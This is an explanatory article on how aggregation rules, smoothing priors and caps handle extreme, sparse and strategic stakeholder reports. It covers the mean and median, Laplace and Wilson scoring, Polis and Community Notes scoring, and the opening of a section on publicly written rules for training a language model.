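# Smoothing priors and caps when AI systems aggregate many stakeholders' stated preferences

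## What goes wrong when stated preferences are simply averaged?

Preference aggregation means turning what many people say they want into one collective result, such as a score, a ranking or a budget. Any procedure that does this is an aggregation rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of the subject, goes back to eighteenth-century French work on elections. It now also applies to AI, because developers and public bodies ask many people for their views and use software to turn the answers into decisions, such as which principles a language model learns or how much grant money each project receives.

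Most people would first try the mean, adding up the reports and dividing by the number of people. Anyone can check it, and it treats every report alike. But it goes wrong in predictable ways because a few people state enormous numbers, many options get hardly any votes, and some people misreport to sway the result. These problems have remedies, but a remedy that suits one use of the reports can be unfair in another.

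### What people report, and where an AI system comes in

Some systems collect only approval or disapproval. On Polis, an online platform for large group discussions, participants agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements written by other participants. Other systems have people choose the better of two options. Annotators, who judge a language model's answers for its developer, typically work this way, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes.

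A pairwise choice doesn't show how strongly someone prefers the winner. If half the choices go to each option, the population may be indifferent or split into two camps with strong, opposing views, and Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person cannot distinguish these cases. A ratio report, such as "A is worth three times B", does show strength. So does a budget division, in which each person submits an ideal split of the money and a rule merges the splits. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (Amster, Akirav and colleagues, 2025) studies this setting. Someone who gives 75 to A and 25 to B has in effect reported a ratio of three, and *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) notes that rules built for ratios can process budget divisions converted this way, provided nobody gives an option zero. A donation can also serve as a report. It costs the donor money,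 which makes idle exaggeration less likely, but its size also reflects how much money the donor has.

In this process, an AI system can predict how participants would have voted on statements they never saw, combine the reports, or be trained on the result. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known example of such training, developers first fit a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a given answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies openings for collective input well beyond that stage, from deciding whether to build a system to choosing the sources it consults once it is running.

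### One enormous number

Suppose five stakeholders compare two programs and say that A is worth 2, 2, 3, 4 and 999 times as much as B. The mean is 202, even though four of the five people put the ratio at 4 or less. If the budget follows the mean, A receives 202 parts out of 203, or 99.5 percent of the money. The median, or middle report, is 3 and would give A 75 percent.

If the fifth person had reported 9,999, the mean would have risen to 2,002, and the rule sets no limit on how much higher a report could push it. A cap would set an upper limit on a report, on one person's influence, or on what one option can receive. The English statistician Francis Galton identified the problem in 1907, when he considered juries that set damages and councils that fix a grant. Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, recounts his view that each juror or councillor ought to have equal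 authority. Its chapter *Statistical Investigations* quotes his objection that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness."

There is a second problem with the 202, and it would remain even if all five people were perfectly sincere. The figure depends on which way round somebody put the question. Take the same five opinions, and ask for B as a fraction of A, or for A's share of a budget:

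| Form of the question | The five answers | Mean | A's budget share from the mean | A's budget share from the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as a multiple of B | 2, 2, 3, 4, 999 | 202 | 99.5% | 75% |
| B as a fraction of A | 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/999 | 0.317 | 75.9% | 75% |
| A's share of the budget | 66.7%, 66.7%, 75%, 80%, 99.9% | 77.6% | 77.6% | 75% |

The stakeholders' preferences did not change between the rows. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give the general reason: a mean is meaningful only where the scale is not arbitrary. Temperatures meet this condition, since averaging in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first, but ratios do not. The median depends only on the order of the values, so it stays consistent when the question changes.

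Ratios are lopsided because opinions that favour B must fit between 0 and 1, while opinions that favour A can take any value above 1. Taking logarithms corrects this by placing "twice" and "half" equally far from "equal". In base 2, each step up is a doubling, so a ratio of 2 is one step above equality, a ratio of one half is one step below, and 4 is two steps above. On that scale 999 is almost ten steps up, which is still far from the other reports but no longer hundreds of times further out.

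### Too few votes

Now suppose people can only approve or disapprove of each option. All 3 voters who saw the first option approved it, and 90 of the 100 who saw the second did. Averaging the votes ranks the first option higher, with 100 percent approval against 90 percent.

Three votes are very weak evidence, though. If 70 percent of the public approves of an option, three randomly chosen voters will all approve it about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). The chance that at least 90 out of 100 would approve it is below one in a hundred thousand. One more disapproval would lower the option with three approvals out of three from 100 to 75 percent, but would lower the option with 90 out of 100 by less than one point. The problem gets worse as the number of options grows. If 200 statements each split the public evenly and each have three votes, about 25 will get unanimous approval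 by chance, and a ranking by raw averages will put all of them above the option with 90 approvals out of 100.

Such sparseness is normal. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) describes how Polis shows each user only a subset of the statements. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) argues that gaps are unavoidable on such platforms because participants come and go, new ideas keep arriving, and eventually there are too many for any one person to read. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) covers 118 Polis conversations with 113,257 participants, the vast majority of whom voted in a single session, which lasted about three minutes on average. Polis recognises people by a browser cookie, so some returning visitors may be counted as new. In conversations with ten percent more statements, participants cast only about two percent more votes.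 If that relation holds when the number of statements doubles, each statement gets about 40 percent fewer votes from the same number of participants.

So an aggregation rule has to estimate the approval rate of most statements. It starts from a prior, which is its estimate before any reports come in, for instance that half the public approves. Smoothing pulls each score towards the prior, most strongly when there are few votes, and this is enough to put the option with 90 approvals back in first place.

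### Reports meant to move the result

The third fault is that people can gain by misreporting their preferences, even when nobody holds extreme opinions and no data is missing. Suppose five people decide what percentage of a budget goes to one project. Four want 40 and the fifth wants 60. If all five report honestly, the mean is 44. If the fifth reports 100, the mean is 52, which is much closer to what that person wants. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting, so the mean is not strategyproof. The median would have been 40 in both cases.

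The other four can exaggerate too. If each reports 25, the mean returns to 40, which is what they wanted, and the fifth person, already at the maximum, cannot raise it again. The result looks reasonable, but all five reports are false, and anyone who later treats them as a record of what people want, for example to train a model, will be misled.

The same problem arises in real schemes. Optimism, a blockchain network, pays projects for past work, and its voters decide how to divide the money. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025) gives an example with two voters and two projects. One voter wants a split of 75 to 25, and the other wants 0 to 100. If both report honestly, the average is 37.5 to 62.5. If the first voter instead claims to want 100 to 0, the average becomes an even split, which is a third closer to what that voter actually wants.

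*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in Karlsruhe in which 120 participants, in groups of five, divided 100 units among three projects. Each participant had an ideal split and earned more the closer the group's result came to it. When votes were averaged, participants largely voted for extremes where the best strategy was easy to see, and none of the 288 group results matched what honest voting would have produced. One person's deviation can prevent a match for the whole group, however, and even under a version of the median only 39 of 288 results matched. Still, it is hard to read the experiment as support for taking averaged reports at face value.

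### Estimating a fact and settling a conflict

Whether a rule that blunts extreme reports improves on the mean depends on what the reports are about. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) separates two traditions, which can be called estimation and settlement. Estimation treats each person's report as a noisy reflection of some underlying truth and judges a rule by how close it comes to that truth. Settlement assumes no such truth and judges the result by the preferences of the people who must live with it.

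In Galton's classic case of estimation, around 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair guessed the weight of an ox. The true figure was 1,198 pounds and the median guess was 1,207, an error of less than one percent. Dietrich and List retell the story as a success for the median, but the mean did even better. Galton (1907), in a letter to *Nature* three weeks after his first report on the contest, put it at 1,197, one pound off. High and low guesses largely cancelled out, and evidently no guess was extreme enough to pull the mean far from the true weight. Galton favored the median mainly because, he argued, any other figure "is condemned in advance by a majority of the voters", who think it too high or too low. That argument rests on the voters' authority, so it would apply even if there were no true value to estimate.

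When a group is estimating a true value, Dietrich and List prove that the median's chance of being exactly right approaches certainty as the group grows. The proof assumes that people err independently, and that each person is more likely than not to avoid overshooting and more likely than not to avoid undershooting. They call these conditions very unrealistic, because people share evidence and so share mistakes. The theorem also doesn't apply to conflicts of interest, where there is no true value to estimate.

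*Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule* (Renault and Trannoy, 2003) shows how the median can leave a large minority with nothing. In its example, a community must divide its school money between Arabic and Hebrew schools, and each family cares about only one kind. Suppose 60 percent want everything for one and 40 percent want everything for the other. The median gives the larger group all the money, although everyone pays the taxes, while the mean divides it 60 to 40. The median is attractive because it doesn't depend on how extreme the reports on either side are, but here that same property lets it disregard 40 percent of the town. The mean's main weakness is that people can shift it by exaggerating, which isn't a problem in this case because every family's true preference is already at one end of the scale.

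If the five stakeholders were forecasting how many jobs A creates for each job that B creates, 999 would almost certainly be a mistake, and a rule that ignored it would lose nothing. But A might be a dialysis clinic and B a park, and the fifth stakeholder might be the only patient among the five. Then 999 could be a sincere answer, and a rule that treated it the same as a 5 would disregard how strongly the person with the most at stake prefers the clinic. A patient, a liar and someone who mistyped can all report the same number, so no formula applied to the reports alone can tell them apart.

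Many ballots combine factual judgments and preferences in a single vote. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend public money, and Rey and Endriss (2023) discuss the example of a new speed camera in *Epistemic Selection of Costly Alternatives*. A vote for the camera mixes a resident's belief about whether it will reduce accidents with their view of whether fewer accidents matter more than a new playground. Theoretical work has mostly treated the two separately. For example, *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026) assumes that all voters share one true measure of each project's worth, and leaves voters with differing preferences to future work.

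The same confusion occurs in AI training. Halpern and colleagues explain that fitting a single reward model treats conflicting preferences as noise around a common truth, and annotators as interchangeable instruments. That is reasonable when only one of two answers contains a factual error, but much less reasonable for a question about religion or politics, where *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the disagreement as irreducible and the task as choosing a principled way to combine the conflicting preferences. Bachmann and colleagues describe the same choice in data labelling, where a developer can either infer one "true" label from the annotators' votes or keep the whole distribution of labels, which preserves a 60 to 40 disagreement in the data.

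Smoothing is partly a statistical choice and partly a value judgment. The share of the public that would approve a statement is a fact, even when the statement is about values, so starting from a prior is sound statistics. But a statement might concern only the deaf members of a community, and only three people might feel able to vote on it. Smoothing would then hold down its score because it has few votes, however good it is, and statistics can't settle whether that is fair.

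## How should an option be scored when few people have voted on it?

The usual way to score an option with few votes goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. He asked how sure anyone can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. An option with three approvals out of three votes raises the same problem, with far fewer observations.

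### Laplace smoothing

Let p be the share of the public that would approve an option if everyone voted. Laplace's rule starts with a uniform prior, which means that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any votes are counted. For a given p, a particular sequence of votes with a approvals and b disapprovals has probability pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ. Because all values of p started out equally likely, this expression also gives their relative plausibility after the votes. For three approvals and no disapprovals it is p³, so a true share of 90 percent is almost six times as plausible as one of 50 percent (0.729 against 0.125).

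To get a single score, the rule averages all the values of p, weighting each by its plausibility. Statisticians call the result the posterior mean. For three approvals, the weighted total is the integral of p × p³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/5, and the weights themselves add up to the integral of p³, which is 1/4. Dividing gives 4/5. For any other votes, the integral of pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ is a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, and the same division leaves a short formula, where n is the total number of votes:

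score = (a + 1) / (n + 2)

The result also follows without calculus. We can picture each voter drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and approving if it falls below p, which is also drawn at random from that range. The n voters' numbers and p make n + 1 points, which divide the range into n + 2 gaps. If we don't know the gaps' lengths, the next voter's number is equally likely to land in any of them. When a of the n voters have approved, a + 1 gaps lie below p, so the next voter approves with probability (a + 1)/(n + 2).

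Laplace smoothing adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary disapproval, called pseudo-counts, to the real votes. The option with 3 approvals out of 3 then scores 4/5, or 80 percent. The option with 90 out of 100 scores 91/102, or 89.2 percent, so it now ranks higher. An option with no votes scores 50 percent.

Polis uses the same two pseudo-counts. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes how the platform applies them within each opinion group, then multiplies the groups' approval rates to get a score for group-aware consensus. It also mentions that the pseudo-counts prevent division by zero.

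### What the prior assumes

Nothing forces a designer to start at one half, or to make the prior worth exactly two votes. The general formula is

score = (a + s × m) / (n + s)

where m is the prior's centre and s is its strength, measured in votes. Laplace smoothing sets m to 0.5 and s to 2. The score is a weighted average of the raw approval rate, with weight n / (n + s), and the centre, with weight s / (n + s). So s is the number of real votes an option needs before its own record counts for as much as the prior. If s is 20 and m stays at one half, 3 out of 3 falls to 56.5 percent, while 90 out of 100 only falls to 83.3.

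A centre of one half can favour or penalise new options, depending on how popular the other options are. Suppose most options have approval around 80 percent. A new option that is just as popular gets 4 approvals from its first 5 voters, and Laplace smoothing scores it at 71.4 percent. An older option with 80 approvals from 100 voters scores 79.4 percent, so the new one ranks lower only because it is newer. When most options are unpopular, newer options rank higher instead, since 1 approval from 5 voters scores 28.6 percent and 20 from 100 scores 20.6 percent. Someone whose proposal is doing badly in that case could gain by withdrawing and resubmitting it, which would restore its score to 50 percent.

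Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, studied 13 Polis datasets and found that most contained several comments with nearly universal approval. Comments added late to such a conversation start well behind. Centring the prior near the comments' average approval rate would remove most of this handicap, and a designer can estimate that average from the votes already cast.

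### Two alternatives, and where the three disagree

Empirical Bayes estimates m and s from the other options. Suppose 200 earlier options have 100 votes each, and their approval rates average 60 percent with a standard deviation of 11.1 percentage points. With 100 votes each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. Subtracting the variance due to chance from the total (11.1² − 4.8²) leaves a true standard deviation of about 10 points. If the true rates follow a beta distribution, the family that includes Laplace's uniform prior, then s equals m(1 − m) divided by their variance, minus 1. Here that is 0.24 / 0.01 − 1, or 23. A prior worth 23 votes is far stronger than Laplace's, because the earlier options had fairly similar approval rates.

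Ranking by a lower confidence bound takes a more suspicious view. It scores an option by the lowest approval rate that is still reasonably compatible with its votes. The Wilson interval, named after the American statistician Edwin Wilson, finds that rate by asking how far below the observed rate r the true rate p could lie before the gap became surprising. At the usual 95 percent level, the limit is the value of p at which r − p equals 1.96 standard errors, that is, 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives

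lower bound = (r + z²/2n − z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 3 out of 3, this simplifies to 3 / (3 + 3.84), or 43.8 percent. The interval's midpoint is a smoothed score with a centre of one half and a strength of 3.84 votes. The lower bound is that midpoint minus a penalty for uncertainty.

Here are five options from the same field under all three methods:

| Votes | Raw rate | Laplace | Wilson lower bound | Empirical Bayes (m = 60%, s = 23) |
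|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 89.2% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 80.0% | 43.8% | 64.6% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 69.6% | 60.4% | 68.1% |
| 40 of 100 | 40% | 40.2% | 30.9% | 43.7% |
| No votes | none | 50.0% | 0% | 60.0% |

All three methods rank the option approved by 90 of 100 voters first, but their rankings differ almost entirely below that. Laplace smoothing ranks an option approved by 3 of 3 voters above one approved by 70 of 100, while the other two methods rank it below. The Wilson bound puts the option with no votes last, below one that 60 percent of its voters rejected.

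That last result is defensible if the ranking determines what to fund or publish and choosing a bad option is worse than missing a good one. It does harm if the ranking also determines what people see. An option at the bottom of the page gets few readers and so few votes, and without votes its lower bound can't rise. The upper end of the interval makes more sense for choosing what to show next, because another vote is most informative where little is known. Empirical Bayes usually gives the best estimates when the new option resembles the old ones, but a handful of earlier options is too few to estimate s, and a new kind of proposal may not resemble them.

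### Small groups

Smoothing a small group's approval rate towards the overall average has the same appeal but a greater drawback. Suppose a city wants to know how each of 100 small groups feels about a proposal. The true approval rates average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and five members of each group vote. The raw rates will typically miss the true rates by about 22 points. Smoothing with m at 50 percent and s at 24, the strength that fits this spread, reduces the typical error to about 9 points without collecting any more votes.

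But if one of the groups is the city's deaf residents, and 90 percent of them want the proposal, their smoothed rate with five votes will average about 57 percent. The raw rate would typically be off by 13 points, while the smoothed rate is off by 33. The group would need 72 votes to bring its expected smoothed rate up to 80 percent. Smoothing reduced the total error because most groups are near the average, but it increased the error for deaf residents.

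If the group has only 40 members and all of them vote, 36 in favour, the formula still returns (36 + 12) / (40 + 24), or 75 percent, even though actual support is 90 percent. The formula goes wrong because it treats the votes as a sample from a much larger public. A better calculation counts the votes already cast as they are and applies the smoothed rate only to members who haven't voted. This corrects the result when everyone has voted, but helps only a little when five of the 40 have. When the question is whether a group differs from the rest, the city would do better to collect more votes from that group.

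### Votes that are missing for a reason

The people who vote are often not a fair sample of those who could have voted, although everything so far has assumed they are. Suppose 1,000 people see a statement and 400 of them support it while 600 oppose it, so true support is 40 percent. If half of the supporters vote but only a tenth of the opponents do, the tally is 200 approvals and 60 disapprovals, a raw approval rate of 76.9 percent. Laplace smoothing lowers this only to 76.7 percent, and even the Wilson lower bound, the most cautious of the three methods, is 71.4 percent.

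Smoothing doesn't help here because it corrects for having few votes, and this option has 260. More votes of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. Weighting each vote by the inverse of its chance of being cast corrects the error. Dividing 200 by one half gives 400 supporters and dividing 60 by one tenth gives 600 opponents, which returns the estimate to 40 percent. However, nobody running an open website knows those chances. A platform that picks people at random and asks them to vote does know whom it invited, although some of them will ignore the request.

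Software can also predict missing votes from the votes of people who have voted similarly. Halpern and colleagues doubt that this can deliver firm guarantees of fair representation. They instead have the platform choose its questions more cleverly.

The task is to pick a short list of comments that represents a whole conversation. In a Polis discussion on ride-sharing in Taiwan, participants submitted 197 comments and each voted on an average of 10.57 of them, roughly 5 percent. The list must meet a standard called justified representation. If the list has k places, then in any group that makes up at least 1/k of the voters and agrees on at least one comment, at least one person must approve of something on the list.

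Even exact approval rates aren't enough to meet this standard. Suppose a list has two places, half of the participants approve only comment 1, and the other half approve both comment 2 and comment 3. Each comment has 50 percent approval, but a list of comments 2 and 3 includes nothing that half of the participants approve. No score that treats comments one at a time, smoothed or not, can detect this problem. The platform has to ask the same people about two of the three comments. Among 197 comments there are 19,306 pairs, and a platform that fixes its questions in advance can't know which pairs matter.

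For longer lists, the platform may need to know about larger combinations too. Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some list lengths, any method that fixes its questions in advance needs a number of voters that grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. Doubling the comments would multiply that minimum by 2,048. For a method that adapts as votes come in, the number of voters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of comments.

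The adaptive method starts with any list of comments and asks incoming voters about those comments and a few others. Each voter adds one point to the list's score for the first comment on it that they approve, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. A voter's approval of a comment therefore adds more to the score if they approve nothing else on the list than if they already approve several. The method swaps in another comment when it would raise the score enough. A refined version reuses old votes and shows promising comments more often.

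The researchers tested this on the 13 Polis datasets, with 87 to 1,000 voters who each judged 20 comments. They first removed comments that more than 60 percent of participants approved, since those make representation too easy. The refined method met a strict test of representation in 83 percent of cases. Choosing the most approved comments fell short in 38 percent of cases, although it had access to every vote. Most of the votes in these datasets were missing, so the researchers had to predict them before running the simulation, and real participants might be less orderly than predicted ones. The proofs also assume that voters arrive at random. If opponents stay away, as in the example of the 1,000 people, adaptive questions won't make up for their absence. Late comments are also a problem, and the researchers suggest a submission deadline.

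### Community Notes

X, the social network, relies on a form of smoothing to decide which corrections its users see. In its Community Notes programme, contributors write short notes on misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). At first a simple majority settled whether a note appeared. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) dates the change to 28 February 2022, when the platform switched to matrix factorisation, a technique from film recommendation that infers hidden traits of raters and items from the pattern of ratings. The model predicts each rating as a sum:

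predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Viewpoint is a position on a single scale that typically corresponds to political orientation, according to Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) in *Gaming Consensus*. They illustrate the scoring by plotting each rater's viewpoint against the rating they gave and drawing the line that fits best. The slope is the note's viewpoint, and the height of the line at the neutral point is the note's score. Enthusiasm from one camp therefore tilts the line, while agreement across camps that the note is good raises its score.

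The fit also smooths the estimates by penalizing large values. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the penalty on a note's score is five times as heavy as the penalty on its viewpoint, so the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint wherever possible. To appear publicly through this main scorer, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass some further checks.

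When 20 raters each rate a note 0.6 higher than their usual generosity predicts, the note's score depends on their viewpoints. If ten have a viewpoint of −0.5 and ten of +0.5, the note's viewpoint can't explain their approval, because tilting it toward one side would fit the other side's ratings worse. With the raters' own traits held fixed, the published penalties then give the note a score of 0.41, just enough to pass. If all 20 are at +0.5, the score is 0.22, and 200 such raters would raise it only to 0.26.

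For a note with balanced support, the score reduces to the smoothing formula from earlier in the section. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty acts like about nine imaginary ratings of zero, so m is 0 and s is 8.97. Whether a note passes the threshold therefore depends on how many ratings it has as well as their average. A note whose raters average 0.8 above their baseline needs 9 ratings to pass, while one at 0.5 needs 36 and one at 0.45 needs 72.

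This can make sense as a way to wait for better evidence, if that evidence comes. Laprevotte reconstructed the main scorer and found 529,847 notes that passed every check except the 0.40 threshold. About a third of them, 178,783, had strong enough average support and lacked only enough ratings. Of those whose rating period had ended, 44 percent received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day, so waiting had the same effect as rejecting them.

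To ease this, X added a second model in November 2025, the Gaussian scorer, which lets it publish notes with fewer ratings after the main scorer has assessed them. From then until the end of August 2026, contributors wrote 857,256 notes and X published 91,670 of them, or 10.7 percent. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a publication rate of 8.3 percent between January 2021 and January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. Most posts have reached their audience by then. Delays have continued since, and at least a tenth of the published notes in Laprevotte's main speed comparison took X more than 35 hours to publish.

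Laprevotte also tested whether a lighter penalty would work better, using ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. These ratings don't depend on who went looking for a note. The study proposes publishing a note if its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes X has already published, on eight measures that include support and opposition from each side. The note must still qualify after one imaginary, maximally hostile rating is added. Applied to the 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 that X had not published, and the random raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X had published (85.8 against 86.5 percent). Laprevotte then loosened a copy of X's scorer until it published as many notes as the new rule. The notes that only the copy published did worse than those that only the new rule published, by 3 points when Laprevotte had lowered the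 threshold and by 11 when Laprevotte had cut the penalty. The copy reproduces the real scorer only moderately well, but this is still decent evidence that the penalty keeps out poor notes and that simply weakening it is the wrong fix.

Coverage is worst on the topics where people disagree most. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found no note on 93.1 percent of the false claims about the US midterm elections that it identified on X, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure includes both claims for which nobody wrote a note and claims whose notes never passed. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim whose notes never passed, that officials had rigged the ballot count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The state's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement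 all disputed it, and both people and AI systems submitted notes, but none passed. A rule that requires agreement between camps will show no note when one camp rejects a well-documented fact. A designer who wants both camps to trust the notes may accept that, but a missing note is then very little evidence of whether a post is true.

The number of notes is also growing faster because X now lets AI systems write them. Eight AI bots write half of all Community Notes, according to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. People still rate the notes, so each note will get fewer votes unless people rate more.

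Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated raters and notes whose true qualities they knew. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm failed to publish only 1.3 percent of the helpful ones. When the simulated ratings were as sparse as real ones, it missed more than 40 percent under every condition they tried. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so sparseness may not explain the whole gap. Errors rose further when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side, which meant that the missing votes were not random. When about 12 percent of raters consistently marked down notes they thought helpful, even without coordinating, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes.

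Something like this has happened on a small scale. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a note refuting a false story about Jacqueline Kennedy reached helpful status within about three hours. The operator of a Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and it lost that status about a day later. The timing suggests that the subscribers caused the change but doesn't prove it. Researchers found at least twenty more such appeals by that channel and one other.

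Manipulators can also push a poor note up. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, examined what coordinated accounts could do to the core model, including many false accounts run by one person (a Sybil attack). Up to 10.7 percent of the notes that scored below the median could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings each. The estimate leaves out X's other defences, such as a requirement of at least four helpful ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale and software that looks for accounts with suspiciously similar records.

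In response, X began to recalculate each note's score using only the ratings it had requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the ordinary one, the note stays hidden. Attackers can't count on being asked to rate the note they are targeting. Selvam and colleagues estimate that inviting a random 1 percent of raters would multiply the cost of an attack by a hundred.

There is still a tradeoff between speed and safety. When Laprevotte simulated adding the proposed rule to X's existing system, a single established account could suppress 5.6 percent of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4 percent. But five accounts working together could get 17.7 percent of their chosen notes published, up from 4.0 percent.

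## What happened when public votes were used to write rules for AI models?

Community Notes uses agreement between camps to decide which notes people see, and similar scoring has been used to choose rules for training a language model. In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on technology, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. They then trained a model on the highest-scoring rules. The vote ran on Polis, so the outcome depended on how Polis sorts people into opinion groups and combines the groups' votes.

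### How Polis groups people and scores statements

Polis records votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Agreement counts as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Most cells stay empty. According to *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the software fills each gap with the statement's average vote and drops anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. It then uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and draws a map from them that places people who vote alike close together.

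Filling in missing votes with averages makes people who voted on few statements look more moderate than they are. To correct this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements is placed twice as far from the centre. Small and colleagues found the ratio without the square root too aggressive, probably because using it means assuming that a few early votes reliably predict all the later ones.

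Next, k-means clustering divides the map into a set number of groups so that people are close to the centre of their own group. Polis tries two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that gives the tightest and best-separated groups. The best number can keep changing early in a conversation, so a new number has to come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it.

A statement's group-aware consensus score is the product of the groups' Laplace-smoothed approval rates. A pass counts as a vote, so it lowers a group's rate as much as a disagree vote does. If 95 percent of one group and 10 percent of another agree with a statement, it scores 0.095, even though more than half of all participants agree with it if the groups are equal in size. A statement with 70 percent agreement in both groups scores 0.49.

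These scores shrink as the number of groups grows. A statement with no votes gets one half from each group, so it scores 1/4 with two groups, 1/8 with three and 1/32 with five. That alone would only make scores from different conversations hard to compare. But the order of statements within one conversation can change too, because each group brings its own two pseudo-counts. Suppose the votes are evenly spread across equal groups:

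| Statement | Score with two groups | Score with three groups |
|---|---|---|
| No votes | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 12 votes, all in favour | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 600 votes, 85% in favour in every group | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The statement with 12 votes leads when the software finds two groups but falls behind when it finds three, even though no votes have changed.

The grouping matters even more to minorities. Suppose 900 people agree with a statement and 100 disagree. The score is about 0.80 if there are two groups of 500 with all the opponents in one of them, but about 0.01 if the clustering puts the opponents in a group of their own. Giving a small united group this much power is deliberate. The Computational Democracy Project presents it as a defence against the tyranny of the majority, though a minority gets this protection only if the software identifies it as a group. The project also warns that the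 metric can vary significantly with the groups chosen.

Polis also uses its estimates to choose which statements people see next. A new statement gets 81 times the weight it would have after many votes, other things being equal, which helps keep it from going unread. But the weight also rises with the square of the approval rate, so a statement with 20 percent approval gets a sixteenth of the weight of one with 80 percent. If a statement's first few votes happen to be unfavorable, it is less likely to be shown to the people whose votes could raise its approval rate.

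### The lowest group or the product

Remesh, another deliberation platform, scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. The organisers typically fix the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding dialogue. *The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, describes this practice and uses "bridging" to mean support from people who otherwise hold opposing views.

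When two statements are equally popular, the better bridge between groups can depend on whether statements are scored by the minimum or the product of the groups' approval rates. For example, suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and each of two statements has 60 approvers. Statement A is approved by 60 percent of each group, or 42 people and 18 people. Statement B is approved by 30 people in each group, which is 43 percent of the larger group and all of the smaller one. A has the higher minimum (0.60 to 0.43), but B has the higher product (0.43 to 0.36).

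The product is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, both approve. B wins under the product because both people approve it in 900 of the 2,100 possible pairs (30 × 30), compared with 756 for A (42 × 18). That measure may suit a mediator looking for a starting point for talks, but it is harder to defend for a rule that will bind everyone, since 57 percent of the larger group don't support B.

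The minimum has a different weakness. It depends entirely on the least favourable group, and when few people vote, that group may be lowest just by chance. If three groups each have a true approval rate of 80 percent and ten people vote in each, the lowest observed rate will average about 69 percent.

Blair and colleagues object that both platforms rely on a single division into groups. People may split one way over taxes and another way over privacy, and one map with a few clusters can miss a divide that matters. They instead treat every other statement as a possible divide. To score statement X, they take another statement Y and measure support for X among people who approve Y and among everyone else. They do this for every Y and average the results. In their example with six voters, two people approve Y and one of those two approves X, while three of the other four approve X. For this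 split, X scores 3/8 if the two approval rates are multiplied (1/2 × 3/4), or 1/2 if the lower rate is used.

They prove that any bridging rule must have this averaged form if it ignores voters' identities, gives the same score when every voter is duplicated, and combines two sets of statements by a weighted average. One version, which they call pairwise disagreement, adds up how often each pair of people who approve a statement disagree about the other statements. In tests on French presidential election data and Polis comments, their measures were significantly more robust to missing votes than Polis's.

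This works better for sparse data, and the score no longer jumps when the software finds an extra cluster. But the average gives a divide more weight the more statements there are about it, so twenty rewordings of one divisive proposal would count twenty times. Somebody would still have to use judgment to remove duplicates.

### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model on a written list of principles, called a constitution. A grader model picks which of two possible answers better fits a principle, and its choices steer the training. Anthropic's staff had written Claude's constitution themselves. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when the public wrote one.

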